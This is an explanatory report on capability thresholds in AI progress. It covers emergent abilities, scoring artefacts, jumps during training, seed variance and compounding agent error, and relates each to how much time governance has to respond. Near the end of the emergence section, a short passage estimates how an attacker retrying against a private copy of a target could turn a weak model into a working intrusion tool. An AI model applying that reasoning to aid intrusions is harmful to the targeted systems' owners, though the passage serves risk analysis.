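# Capability thresholds in AI progress and the time they leave for governance

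## What a capability threshold is and how it can cost governance time

A capability threshold is the level of ability above which an artificial intelligence (AI) system becomes useful for a kind of task. For example, a translation program that garbles every third sentence is no help with a contract, but it may do most of a translator's work once it garbles only one sentence in a thousand. Researchers, companies and officials often picture AI progress as a series of such thresholds, and some call this picture the capability ladder. This matters for governance because laws, safety tests and company safeguards take time to prepare. If a dangerous ability arrives soon after the first credible warning, the measures against it may not yet be in force.

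The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with advisers from more than 30 countries, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too soon can entrench measures that do not work, but those that wait for conclusive data can leave the public exposed. How serious the dilemma is depends largely on how much time there is between the warning and the harm.

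### Basic terms

The AI systems in this report are mostly large language models. Such a model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters, which its developer adjusts by training it on text and other data. It takes in and puts out text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training usually starts with predicting the next token across a very large body of text. Later rounds teach the model to follow instructions or solve problems.

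Training compute is the number of arithmetic steps it takes to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, GPT-3 (2020) about 3 × 10²³, and GPT-4 (2023) between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵. Models have tended to improve as training compute grew, so forecasters and lawmakers watch it.

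A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, and it can distinguish between models only over a limited range of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that a bad model and a terrible one both score 0%, and that two very good models are just as hard to tell apart near the maximum score. The paper's solution is to give every model one number for capability and every benchmark one number for difficulty, much like chess ratings. The research group Epoch AI publishes a score of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

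The context window is the amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. It held about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3, 32,000 in GPT-4 at its release and more than a million in Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. A reasoning model is trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to work through a problem in writing before it answers. Such a model uses more computing power to produce each answer, and Bengio and colleagues report particularly large gains from this on complex tasks in mathematics, software engineering and science.

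An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop to finish a task of many steps. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a language model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary code that calls the model, passes its output to tools such as a web browser, feeds the results back and repeats, with no person steering each step. The same model can therefore fall short of a threshold in one harness and pass it in another.

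### Three meanings of "threshold"

Sometimes the ability itself jumps, and a new model scores far higher than anyone would have predicted by extending the trend from earlier models. The best-known candidates are emergent abilities, on which smaller models perform near chance level and larger ones well above it.

A threshold can also come from a steady trend that passes a fixed bar. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. For a firm whose smallest useful repair job takes twenty minutes, agents would have suddenly gone from useless to useful during that year, even if the length of task they could manage (their time horizon) had grown smoothly.

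Companies and governments also set thresholds in their rules. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines capability thresholds as "predefined model capabilities at which additional safety measures are deemed necessary". *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the model evaluation organisation METR, finds such thresholds across the policies of twelve AI developers. Governments have instead based thresholds on training compute. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the US Executive Order 14110, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶. A model need not change in any special way at either number. Governments use compute as a proxy for capability, while companies use capability as a proxy for risk, which is even harder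 to evaluate.

These meanings require different evidence. Showing that an ability jumped requires the earlier trend and a result well off it. Forecasters can use a steady trend to estimate when AI will cross a threshold, but only if someone knows where the threshold is. For many real uses, nobody knows until the tool starts to work. A threshold written into a rule is exact, but it may be set in the wrong place.

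A capability threshold can be a line in a rule or a point where an ability changes in kind, and the two are easily confused. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a proposal for rules on offensive cyber capability, combines them in a ladder that runs from help with multi-step operations, through autonomous discovery of software vulnerabilities, to autonomous intrusion against well-defended targets. It "places one rung at each regime transition", so each rung is a line in a rule, justified by the claim that the ability changes in kind there. Yet the paper also notes that discovering vulnerabilities and writing the code to exploit them advance at different rates, so a model could be strong at one and weak at the other.

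### Where the ladder picture comes from

The phrase "capability ladder" doesn't seem to have a single source. A glossary entry, Envisioning's *Capability Ladder*, names no author, traces the intuition to early AI research and says the phrase became prominent around 2021, but gives no evidence for that date. The meaning isn't settled either. *The Capability Ladder* (2026), a framework for training workers, uses the phrase for five degrees of autonomy in the AI systems that people learn to supervise. The underlying idea comes from several published scales and from two ideas about what moves a system up them.

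Many of the scales lead towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, ranks systems against people, treating narrow and general systems separately. An "Emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. "Competent" begins at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at the 90th and "Exceptional" at the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The paper rated AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as superhuman but narrow, and ChatGPT in September 2023 as general but only Emerging.

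These levels are fixed cutoffs on a scale of human performance, and a system can move gradually from the 89th percentile to the 90th without any abrupt internal change. Still, Morris and colleagues say that higher levels "unlock" new ways of working with AI, from a tool that a person fully controls up to a fully autonomous agent, although designers may choose less autonomy than a system could support. They add that progress between levels may be nonlinear, because a system that gains the ability to learn new skills may reach the next level sooner, and that international relations could suffer if progress outruns regulation or diplomacy.

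OpenAI's scale sorts systems by the kind of work they do. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists its five levels: chatbots, "reasoners" that solve problems at a human level, agents that take actions, "innovators" that aid invention, and AI that can do the work of an organisation. According to Quartz, a reasoner should match a person with a doctorate but no tools, and an agent should be able to act for its user for several days. OpenAI's leaders told staff in July 2024 that their systems were at the first level and "on the cusp" of the second. Each level sounds like a new kind of behaviour, but the reported wording includes no test for whether a system has reached it. Axios objected that "human-level problem solving" could be as hard to define as AGI, a term Fortune (2024) also found hard to define.

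Newer work casts doubt on using a single scale of capability levels. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) derives five levels from the ways in which agents fail, with tool use at the bottom and common-sense reasoning at the top, and reports that even leading models sometimes fail at tool use. Some of the DeepMind researchers behind the 2023 scale have since turned to profiles of separate abilities. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose testing systems on ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and comparing each result with a broad sample of adults. A system could then beat 99% of people on one faculty and fall below the median on another. If real profiles are that uneven, no single level describes a system, and a warning about one ability may reveal little about the rest.

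In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a continuous scale instead of separate levels. Ngo calls a system a "t-AGI" if it outperforms most experts at most kinds of mental work when each expert gets time t per task. A 1-second AGI recognises objects in images, a 1-hour AGI writes short articles and sits exams, and a 1-month AGI carries out projects such as founding a startup. In the discussion below the post, Ngo guessed that t would grow tenfold about every eighteen months. One reader replied that growth would start slower and then accelerate as AI took over AI research. Another doubted that time is the right measure, because summarising an enormous book and designing a new kind of laser sensor may each take a person a month, but only the sensor requires a month of building new concepts. Ngo agreed that AI would not master all month-long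 tasks at once, but still expected it to master them closer together than one would otherwise think.

Aschenbrenner's idea of "unhobbling" explains why usefulness might rise in steps while training compute grows smoothly. He argues that simple obstacles keep a trained model from using some of its abilities. It may have to answer without working through the problem first, lack tools, or see only a few pages of text. Removing an obstacle makes the ability usable, often for a small fraction of the cost of the original training. Aschenbrenner cites METR's results on a set of agent tasks, where the GPT-4 base model scored 5%, the version that OpenAI had trained further for release scored 20%, and better training, tools and harnesses later raised the score to nearly 40%. All three systems used the same base model, so these gains would not change the total under a rule that counts only the compute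 of the original training run. The argument is weaker as a forecast, because nobody can list in advance which obstacles remain or how much each one holds back.

### Governance time

Governance time is the time between credible warning of a capability and the date it can cause large effects. To put a number on it, suppose that one index measures the ability in question. At the warning level, tests give credible notice that the dangerous ability is coming. At the danger level, a system can cause large effects. Then:

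governance time = (danger level − warning level) ÷ pace

Pace is the number of index points that the best systems gain in a year.

In a hypothetical case, the warning comes 8 points below the danger level and capability rises 15 points a year, so governance time is 8/15 of a year, or 6.4 months. That time would be shorter if one new model gained 4 points at once after the warning, if the pace doubled, or if both happened.

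| Case | Points left to cover at the steady pace | Pace (points a year) | Governance time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 8 | 15 | 6.4 months |
| A 4-point jump | 4 | 15 | 3.2 months |
| Doubled pace | 8 | 30 | 3.2 months |
| Jump and doubled pace | 4 | 30 | 1.6 months |

Whether any of these is enough depends on response time, which is how long an institution takes to get from a warning to a measure in force. An agency that needs five months would finish about six weeks early under steady progress and too late in every other row.

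The jump and the doubled pace each shorten this agency's time by 3.2 months. A faster pace shows up in the scores of earlier models, so an agency that keeps measuring can revise its deadline before the warning comes, but scores look normal before a jump. The agency would have had to set its warning level 4 points lower, for a gap of 12, to keep the full 6.4 months despite a 4-point jump. It would need a gap of 16 for a doubled pace and 20 for both together. A jump of 8 points would leave no time, while a faster pace alone always leaves some.

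Real proposals take much the same approach to widening the gap. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes "a significant buffer" between the capabilities a developer must report and those that would trigger a pause. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) would place the warning at precursory capabilities, the smaller skills that a dangerous action requires, and treat these as "penultimate redlines". Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in models, argues that a shared list of such skills would give clearer early warning and allow more timely intervention. Placing the warning at precursory capabilities depends on the smaller skills appearing well before the dangerous one, and it gives no advance warning if both first appear in the same model.

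The danger level is just as hard to place, because it depends on the harm. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) distinguishes between when a capability is demonstrated, when it is deployed, and when it changes society more widely, which may be much later. A model that can help design dangerous pathogens is a concern as soon as it exists, so safety policy should be based on when capabilities are demonstrated and on the shorter of the plausible timelines. Labour policy can wait for measurable effects on jobs and wages if the disruption unfolds over years. The same model may therefore give a labour ministry years to respond while leaving a biosecurity agency no time.

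Institutions can also shorten response time, without changing governance time, by using if-then commitments. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) describes these as arrangements in which a threshold triggers measures that the parties have agreed on beforehand, including who acts and how. Where neither remedy is available, the remaining option is to hold a system back until it has passed an assessment. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) prioritizes assessment before deployment where urgency is high and the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. One of its criteria for urgency is a short time for effective intervention.

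### The argument as a chain of claims

The case for worrying about capability thresholds is a chain of four claims:

1. Capability thresholds exist in AI systems or in their uses, and not only in rules.
2. Passing one unlocks a range of new behaviour, beyond a slightly better score on old tasks.
3. AI systems now reach them faster, or with less warning, than they used to.
4. Institutions cannot respond in the time that is left.

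Evidence for one link does little to support the next. Abilities might jump on benchmarks without changing what anyone can do with a model. New behaviours might arrive in quick succession and still give ample notice if tests detect their components early. The last claim depends as much on institutions as on AI. In the invented case, an agency that can act within a month acts in time in every row of the table. An agency that needs three years would be late because of its own slowness, even if progress ran at half the assumed pace and never jumped.

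## Do abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

The claim that capability thresholds exist in AI systems themselves, and not only in rules, rests largely on a difference between how loss and task scores change as models grow. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average of −log p over a large body of text, where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Loss falls smoothly as developers add parameters, data and training compute, following curves that researchers call scaling laws. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) note in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that these curves span more than seven orders of magnitude. On some tasks, however, scores stay at chance level across a wide range of model sizes and then climb steeply.

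### The first examples

Wei and colleagues called abilities that follow this pattern emergent, and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extending the trend from smaller models. One of their examples is arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP (13 billion parameters), and Google's LaMDA models did so until it reached about 10²³ FLOP (68 billion parameters). Another example is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects with four options per question. Models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP scored well above chance.

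Some techniques also began to help only at larger scales. Asking a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, known as chain-of-thought prompting, helped only models trained with about 10²³ FLOP or more. Training models to follow instructions lowered performance on new tasks for those trained with 7 × 10²¹ FLOP or less.

Experts also misread the failures. When the largest GPT-3 model scored at chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, its developers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with a similar design and about eight times as much compute.

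Current models do all of these tasks easily, so the examples are useful mainly as evidence of how abilities appear. They don't show that any ability requires a fixed model size. Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower the scale required, and *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. Meta's LLaMA-13B beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less training compute, because Meta used more text and filtered it better.

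Ganguli and colleagues wrote in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that performance is predictable in general but can emerge "quite unpredictably and abruptly" on a specific task. If that holds for dangerous tasks, a developer could test every existing model, find no dangerous abilities, and then train a model that has them. That would leave almost no time for governance, even if AI progressed slowly on average.

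### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a task requires an answer of L tokens and the model gets each token right with probability p. If errors are independent and only a perfect answer counts, then:

share of answers correct = p^L

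For a ten-token answer, the formula gives:

| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens expected per answer | Answers entirely correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.70 barely changes the all-or-nothing score, while raising it from 0.70 to 0.90 adds 32 percentage points. The middle column shows steady progress, but anyone who saw only the last column would conclude that the ability appeared somewhere after the second row.

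Small tests strengthen the illusion that abilities appear suddenly. At a per-token accuracy of 0.50, about one answer in a thousand is correct, so a model will usually score zero on a 100-question test and look wholly incapable. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors aren't independent. If mistakes cluster in the same answers, more answers are fully correct than the formula predicts, and the curve is less steep but still bends.

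They tested the idea on GPT-3 models of four sizes, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. Under all-or-nothing scoring, accuracy on longer answers jumped suddenly as the models grew. When the researchers scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly with size. With a larger test set, even the smallest model performed above chance under all-or-nothing scoring.

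They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found that over 92% of the emergent abilities others had reported there appeared under just two metrics. One requires an exact match with the target text. The other gives full credit on a multiple-choice question if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option, and no credit otherwise. They also deliberately produced sudden jumps in image models. The error of networks that compress and reconstruct pictures fell smoothly as the networks grew, but a sharp "ability" appeared once the researchers counted only pictures whose error was below a chosen cutoff.

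This is strong evidence that a scoring rule can create a jump, and that it did so in the arithmetic examples that made emergence famous. The 92% figure is weaker evidence, because it only counts the metrics under which people reported jumps. It doesn't show that each of those jumps would vanish under another metric, or that the remaining 8% are real. Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that BIG-Bench offers so many combinations of task, metric and model family that some would look like jumps by chance. They say they aren't claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

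Wei and colleagues had themselves found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers improved at model sizes where the scores were still near chance. But they couldn't tell from this at what size the scores would rise sharply. Smooth improvement in the loss is useful as a warning only if someone knows how to predict scores from it.

### Transitions that survive a smoother score

Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on twelve datasets and plotted each score against loss rather than model size. Models with the same loss got nearly the same score, whatever their size. On eight datasets, including reading comprehension and commonsense questions, scores rose from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU and a Chinese exam collection, plus maths word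 problems in both languages), scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb.

Du and colleagues also replaced accuracy on the two exam collections with a continuous measure, the probability that the model gave to the correct option, and the bend remained. They then tried the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make LaMDA's jumps disappear. It adds up the squared gaps between a model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. The Brier score did improve before loss reached 2.2, but Du and colleagues explain why this can mislead. On a question with four options, a model that gives each one a probability of 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, while a model that is confidently wrong scores up to 2. A model can therefore lower its score to 0.75 by learning to spread its probability evenly, without knowing any more answers. The models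 in this experiment did no better than 0.75 until they reached the threshold.

Du and colleagues found that scores climb gradually after the threshold, though, rather than leaping, so a developer who tests often would see the ability while it was still weak. Forecasting the threshold is difficult because scores stay flat before it and don't indicate how far away it is. Nor can anyone apply the threshold of 2.2 to other models, because loss depends on the training text and on how the developer divides it into tokens.

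Some tasks may be impossible for models with too few layers. A transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, passes its input through a stack of layers, and each layer can do only so much sequential work. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve at a given difficulty with fewer than a certain number of layers, and offers this as a counterexample to the mirage argument. The result is good evidence against the claim that no threshold is real. It is less clear how much it explains about large models, since they have many layers and can also write down intermediate results and read them back.

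### Jumps inside a single training run

Sharp changes are easiest to see within a single training run, where the size of the model is fixed. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies Pythia, a family of models whose developers saved copies throughout training. It covers five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten runs of each. In one task, the model saw a sequence of numbers, then the start of the same sequence again, and had to supply the next number.

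For most of training, models assigned a very low probability to the right number. That probability then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. Larger models made the jump earlier on average. All ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, while some runs of the smaller models never did. All-or-nothing scoring cannot explain the jump, because the results are measured as probabilities.

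Baherwani and colleagues also found a cause. In a transformer, a mechanism called attention determines which earlier tokens the model draws on, and it is divided into many units called heads. The jump came when some heads stopped spreading their attention evenly and began to focus on the previous token or on the earlier copy of the sequence. The researchers took the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump and imposed them on the version of the model saved just before it, which was enough to recover most of the missing performance.

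Artificial tasks let researchers vary the difficulty. In one, a small model had to compute each output bit from 3 specific input bits out of 16. Its loss stayed flat for long stretches and then dropped each time the model found the right inputs for one more output. When the researchers nudged its attention towards the right bits, it learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once. The slow part seems to be finding a few relevant items among many irrelevant ones. In these experiments, longer inputs made learning more abrupt.

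Grokking is an older and more extreme case. As Hong and Hong (2025) recount in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Power and colleagues trained small networks on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The networks soon fitted their training examples almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new ones. After much more training, they abruptly began to get the new ones right too. A later mathematical model by Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel treats this as a switch between two competing solutions, one that memorises the examples and one that follows the rule.

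Grokking shows that performance can change suddenly long after training appears to have finished. Its relevance to large models is uncertain because the classic experiments trained models on a small dataset many times over. Du and colleagues note that large language models usually underfit their training text as a whole, although a model may already have fitted particular patterns in it, such as addition.

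An ability can improve suddenly during training. If a smaller model's training ends before that jump and a larger model's ends after it, someone who compares only the finished models would see the ability appear with size, even though the smaller model might have acquired it with more training.

### Luck between training runs

Developers usually train one model at each size, so a chart of ability against size has one point per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the training data.

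At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. The most common result jumped at a certain size. The share of successful runs and their average score both rose gradually, apart from one abrupt step between two and three layers. On a similar counting task, the researchers could pick one random seed whose scores improved smoothly with size and another whose scores jumped, although the data and settings were identical. The two groups in the addition task remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure based on loss.

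Retraining a large model hundreds of times would cost too much, so they approximated it. They took two models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, reset the last attention layer and the output layer at random, and trained the models further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 different resets for each mixture. The results for the model with 0.5 billion parameters depended on the share of MMLU questions:

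- At 5%, most runs scored near zero.
- At 10%, the runs split into a group near zero and a group at 25% or above, which is the level of guessing.
- Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or better.

The model with 1.5 billion parameters reached that level consistently with 10%.

The low group failed because it did not give valid multiple-choice answers. Much of this jump was therefore a matter of format, and a model may have relevant knowledge that the test cannot detect until the model learns that format. Resetting two layers is also only a rough stand-in for training a large model from scratch. Even so, the result suggests that when one model lacks an ability, another model of the same size may still have it.

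Suppose one in ten training runs at a given model size produces a dangerous ability. A developer who trains a single model has a 90% chance of not finding it. If ten developers each train one independently, the chance that at least one gets the ability is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. In the addition experiment, the first successful runs appeared at sizes well below the one where success became typical. A regulator who relies on the typical result would learn too late that the ability was possible.

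### What averages hide and what they create

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that loss falls smoothly even if single skills arrive abruptly, because the loss is an average. If a benchmark tested 100 skills equally, and each went from 0 to 100% overnight but on a different night, the overall score would rise one point at a time and look steady.

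To find such hidden jumps, they trained a 9-million-parameter model to add three-digit numbers and recorded its loss on each digit of 1,250 answers. They first grouped the digits by the shape of their loss curves. The groups reflected a digit's position in the answer but not whether it required carrying a one. Even in the group with the highest share of carries, only 51% of the digits required one. They then split each change in loss into parts, according to the direction in which training had moved the model's parameters, and grouped the digits again. The highest share of carries in any group rose to 97%. About 36% of the new groups showed a sudden improvement after the overall loss had levelled off, compared with none under the first method.

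A 40-million-parameter model of English gave similar results for particular grammatical constructions. These are small models and narrow skills, and a sudden change along one direction doesn't necessarily give the model a new ability that a user would notice. But the experiment shows that a smooth overall curve is no evidence against sudden changes in its components.

Averaging can also create a bend. Take a benchmark in which half the questions are easy and half are hard, with a tempting wrong answer to each hard one. Larger models might at first fall for the tempting answer more often, and only later see through it. Scores across five model sizes could then look like this:

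| Model size | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| 4 | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| 5 | 70% | 30% | 50% |

From the average alone, it would seem that nothing happened until the fourth model, although scores on the easy questions rose by the same amount at every step. These numbers are invented, but real scores do sometimes fall before they rise. In Zhao and colleagues' counting task, average accuracy fell over some ranges of model size because fewer runs succeeded, while the successful runs kept improving. A forecaster who separates questions by difficulty, and runs by outcome, is more likely to predict the change.

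### Predicting an emergent ability

Some of this work can give earlier warning. The simplest step is to use larger tests and scores that give partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a model's accuracy on single digits roughly predicts how its accuracy on whole arithmetic answers falls as the answers get longer, so a tester could estimate when models will start getting long answers right. This works where the underlying skill improves smoothly.

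On tasks where the score stays flat until loss falls to a threshold, a developer can use a small model to find the threshold for a larger one. In experiments by Du and colleagues, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens followed the same curve of score against loss as a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 2.5 trillion. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the small model needed about one eighteenth as much. The developer could then use scaling laws to estimate when a larger model will reach the threshold. But one model has to pass the threshold before anyone can locate it, and the estimate applies only to models with the same training text and design.

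*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell and colleagues, 2024) uses fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on examples of one task, to predict emergent abilities. Zhao and colleagues report that fine-tuning made some abilities emerge at smaller model sizes, which suggests that the small models had the capacity but had seen too few examples. Safety testers could therefore use fine-tuning as an early warning. If a small model can do a dangerous task after a little extra training, a larger one may soon do it without any. The warning could come too early, though, because success after fine-tuning doesn't show when models will be able to do the task without it.

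Researchers have been better at explaining jumps in ability by looking inside models than at predicting them. Baherwani and colleagues could make an ability appear earlier by imposing certain attention patterns, but they took those patterns from a later copy of the same model, which already had the ability.

All these methods also require the tester to choose the task in advance. Wei and colleagues observed that models can perform many tasks that developers didn't explicitly train them for, and that probably nobody knows the full list. Forecasting a named ability, such as finding software vulnerabilities, is a realistic goal, but none of these methods would reveal an ability that nobody had thought to test.

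### Which jumps are real, and which scores matter for harm

The jumps in GPT-3's arithmetic were largely artefacts of scoring, as are any others that vanish when a tester gives partial credit or asks more questions. The sudden changes during training are real, at least for narrow skills in small models, because they show up in continuous measures and researchers have traced some of them to specific changes in attention. The bends that Du and colleagues found are also real, but gentler. Differences between models trained from different random seeds are real too, though the odds that a model succeeds may change slowly with size. None of these studies shows a broad and dangerous ability appearing suddenly.

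A broad ability could still arrive that way if it depends on many narrow skills at once. An average over ten skills rises each time the model gains one. A task that needs all ten stays out of reach until the last one arrives, and then becomes possible all at once. Tests of the separate skills would give warning in that case, which supports the proposals to watch for precursory capabilities. (The jump that came with reasoning models had a different source, a new training method.)

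Many harms depend on complete success, just as the all-or-nothing score does, so Schaeffer went too far in suggesting, in an article by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that people can perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities. A program that breaks into a computer has to work from beginning to end, and one with 90% of its steps right may achieve nothing. If the task takes ten steps, the table's column for entirely correct answers describes the danger, and it goes from 3% to 35% while the accuracy of each step rises from 0.70 to 0.90. A similar jump happens whenever a steady trend passes a fixed threshold. Partial credit is better for forecasting, but it doesn't make the change in what an attacker can do any more gradual.

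The all-or-nothing score at which harm becomes likely depends on whether the attacker can retry. An attacker who can test each attempt on a private copy of the target needs only one success. At an accuracy of 0.70 per step, a single attempt works 2.8% of the time, but at least one of 100 independent attempts works 94% of the time. A model can therefore make this attacker dangerous while its benchmark score is still near zero. An attacker who gets only one attempt, and cannot check it beforehand, would need a model close to the bottom row of the table.

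## How steady improvement can pass a fixed bar suddenly

A system's results can improve suddenly even when its skill grows steadily. Against a fixed rival or on a task of fixed difficulty, its chance of success usually follows an S-curve as its skill grows. The chance stays near zero while the system is far behind, climbs quickly as it catches up, and flattens out near 100%. Even if skill grows by the same amount every year, someone who sees only the results will see years of almost no success and then a rapid rise.

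### Chess, horses and office questions

Chess is a good test case because the Elo rating system converts skill directly into results. If a program's rating is D points above a player's, then:

program's expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. The table compares a program that gains 50 rating points a year with a player whose rating never changes.

| Year | Program's rating minus player's | Program's expected score |
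|---|---|---|
| 0 | −800 | 1% |
| 4 | −600 | 3% |
| 8 | −400 | 9% |
| 12 | −200 | 24% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% |
| 20 | +200 | 76% |
| 24 | +400 | 91% |

The program gains 400 points between years 0 and 8 and another 400 between years 12 and 20. Its expected score rises by 8 percentage points in the first period and by 52 in the second.

Andy Jones, one of the first researchers at the AI developer Anthropic, uses chess in his short essay *Horses* (2025) as an example of steady progress that led to sudden "equivalence". Jones writes that computer chess improved by 50 Elo points a year for forty years, and that a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 but lose 90% ten years later. Steady gains can reverse the results this quickly, but his numbers are inconsistent. Moving from an expected score of 10% to 90% takes 763 points, or about 15 years at 50 points a year. In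 ten years, the computer's expected score would rise only from 10% to 66%.

The starting date is also too late. The Swedish Chess Computer Association, which ranked programs by playing them against each other, rated the best one at 2607 at the end of 2000. Scoring 90% against it would have taken a rating of almost 3,000, higher than any human has reached. Against a grandmaster rated 2500, the best program on the Swedish list reached an expected score of about 10% in 1990 and 90% in 2006. That is 16 years, close to what the formula gives. (The association calibrated its ratings with games against people in 2000, so comparisons with humans in other years are rougher.)

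Chess AI improved steadily. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump in the Swedish ratings between 1984 and 2018 equal to ten or more years of earlier progress. The largest jump, in 2008, was equal to about four years and came partly from faster hardware.

How sudden the change looks depends on the bar. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* dates the first program of human standard to 1957 at the latest and the first with a higher rating than any person to 2006, so crossing the human range took about half a century. As a program improves, its chance of winning a long match rises faster than its chance of winning a single game. If there are no draws, a program that wins 40% of its games has a 15% chance of winning a 25-game match, and one that wins 60% has an 85% chance. If a program gains 50 rating points a year, its chance of winning the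 match goes from 15% to 85% in less than three years, while the same change for a single game takes about twelve.

Jones's other historical example is the horse. He writes that steam engines appeared around 1700 and improved by 20% a decade for two centuries. By his account, this had no effect on horses for the first 120 years, but 90% of those in the United States disappeared between 1930 and 1950. At that rate, engines would improve about 38-fold over two centuries, but only 44% in the two decades when the horses disappeared.

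This example is weaker than chess, because more than one thing changed. Steam took over long-distance haulage and factory machinery, but horses went on ploughing fields and pulling carts, and in England the number of working horses peaked only in 1901. The internal combustion engine, a new kind of engine that suited farms and roads, then displaced them. The number of horses also depended on how quickly their owners bought machines, which can lag well behind what the machines can do.

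Jones's last example is his own job. In 2024, he and other early employees answered about 4,000 questions a month from new hires. Anthropic's model Claude became good enough to answer some of them that December, and six months later 80% of the questions had stopped coming. The essay doesn't separate improvements in Claude from colleagues getting used to asking it, so this is weak evidence about the pace of AI progress. It does show how little notice people may get before a model passes the bar for part of their work.

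### How small errors compound

For a task with many steps, the bar is the number of steps. The formula for exact answers, p^L, applies to an agent's actions as well as to tokens, so an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without error only 37% of the time.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, replaces steps with time. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where the minutes are those a person would need. Then:

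chance of success = 0.5^(t/h)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Ord compares h to the half-life of a radioactive atom. Doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The next table applies the formula to a task that takes a person eight hours. It assumes that h doubles every seven months, roughly the rate in the data Ord used.

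| Month | Half-life (h) | Success on the eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 0.4% |
| 7 | 2 hours | 6% |
| 14 | 4 hours | 25% |
| 21 | 8 hours | 50% |
| 28 | 16 hours | 71% |
| 35 | 32 hours | 84% |

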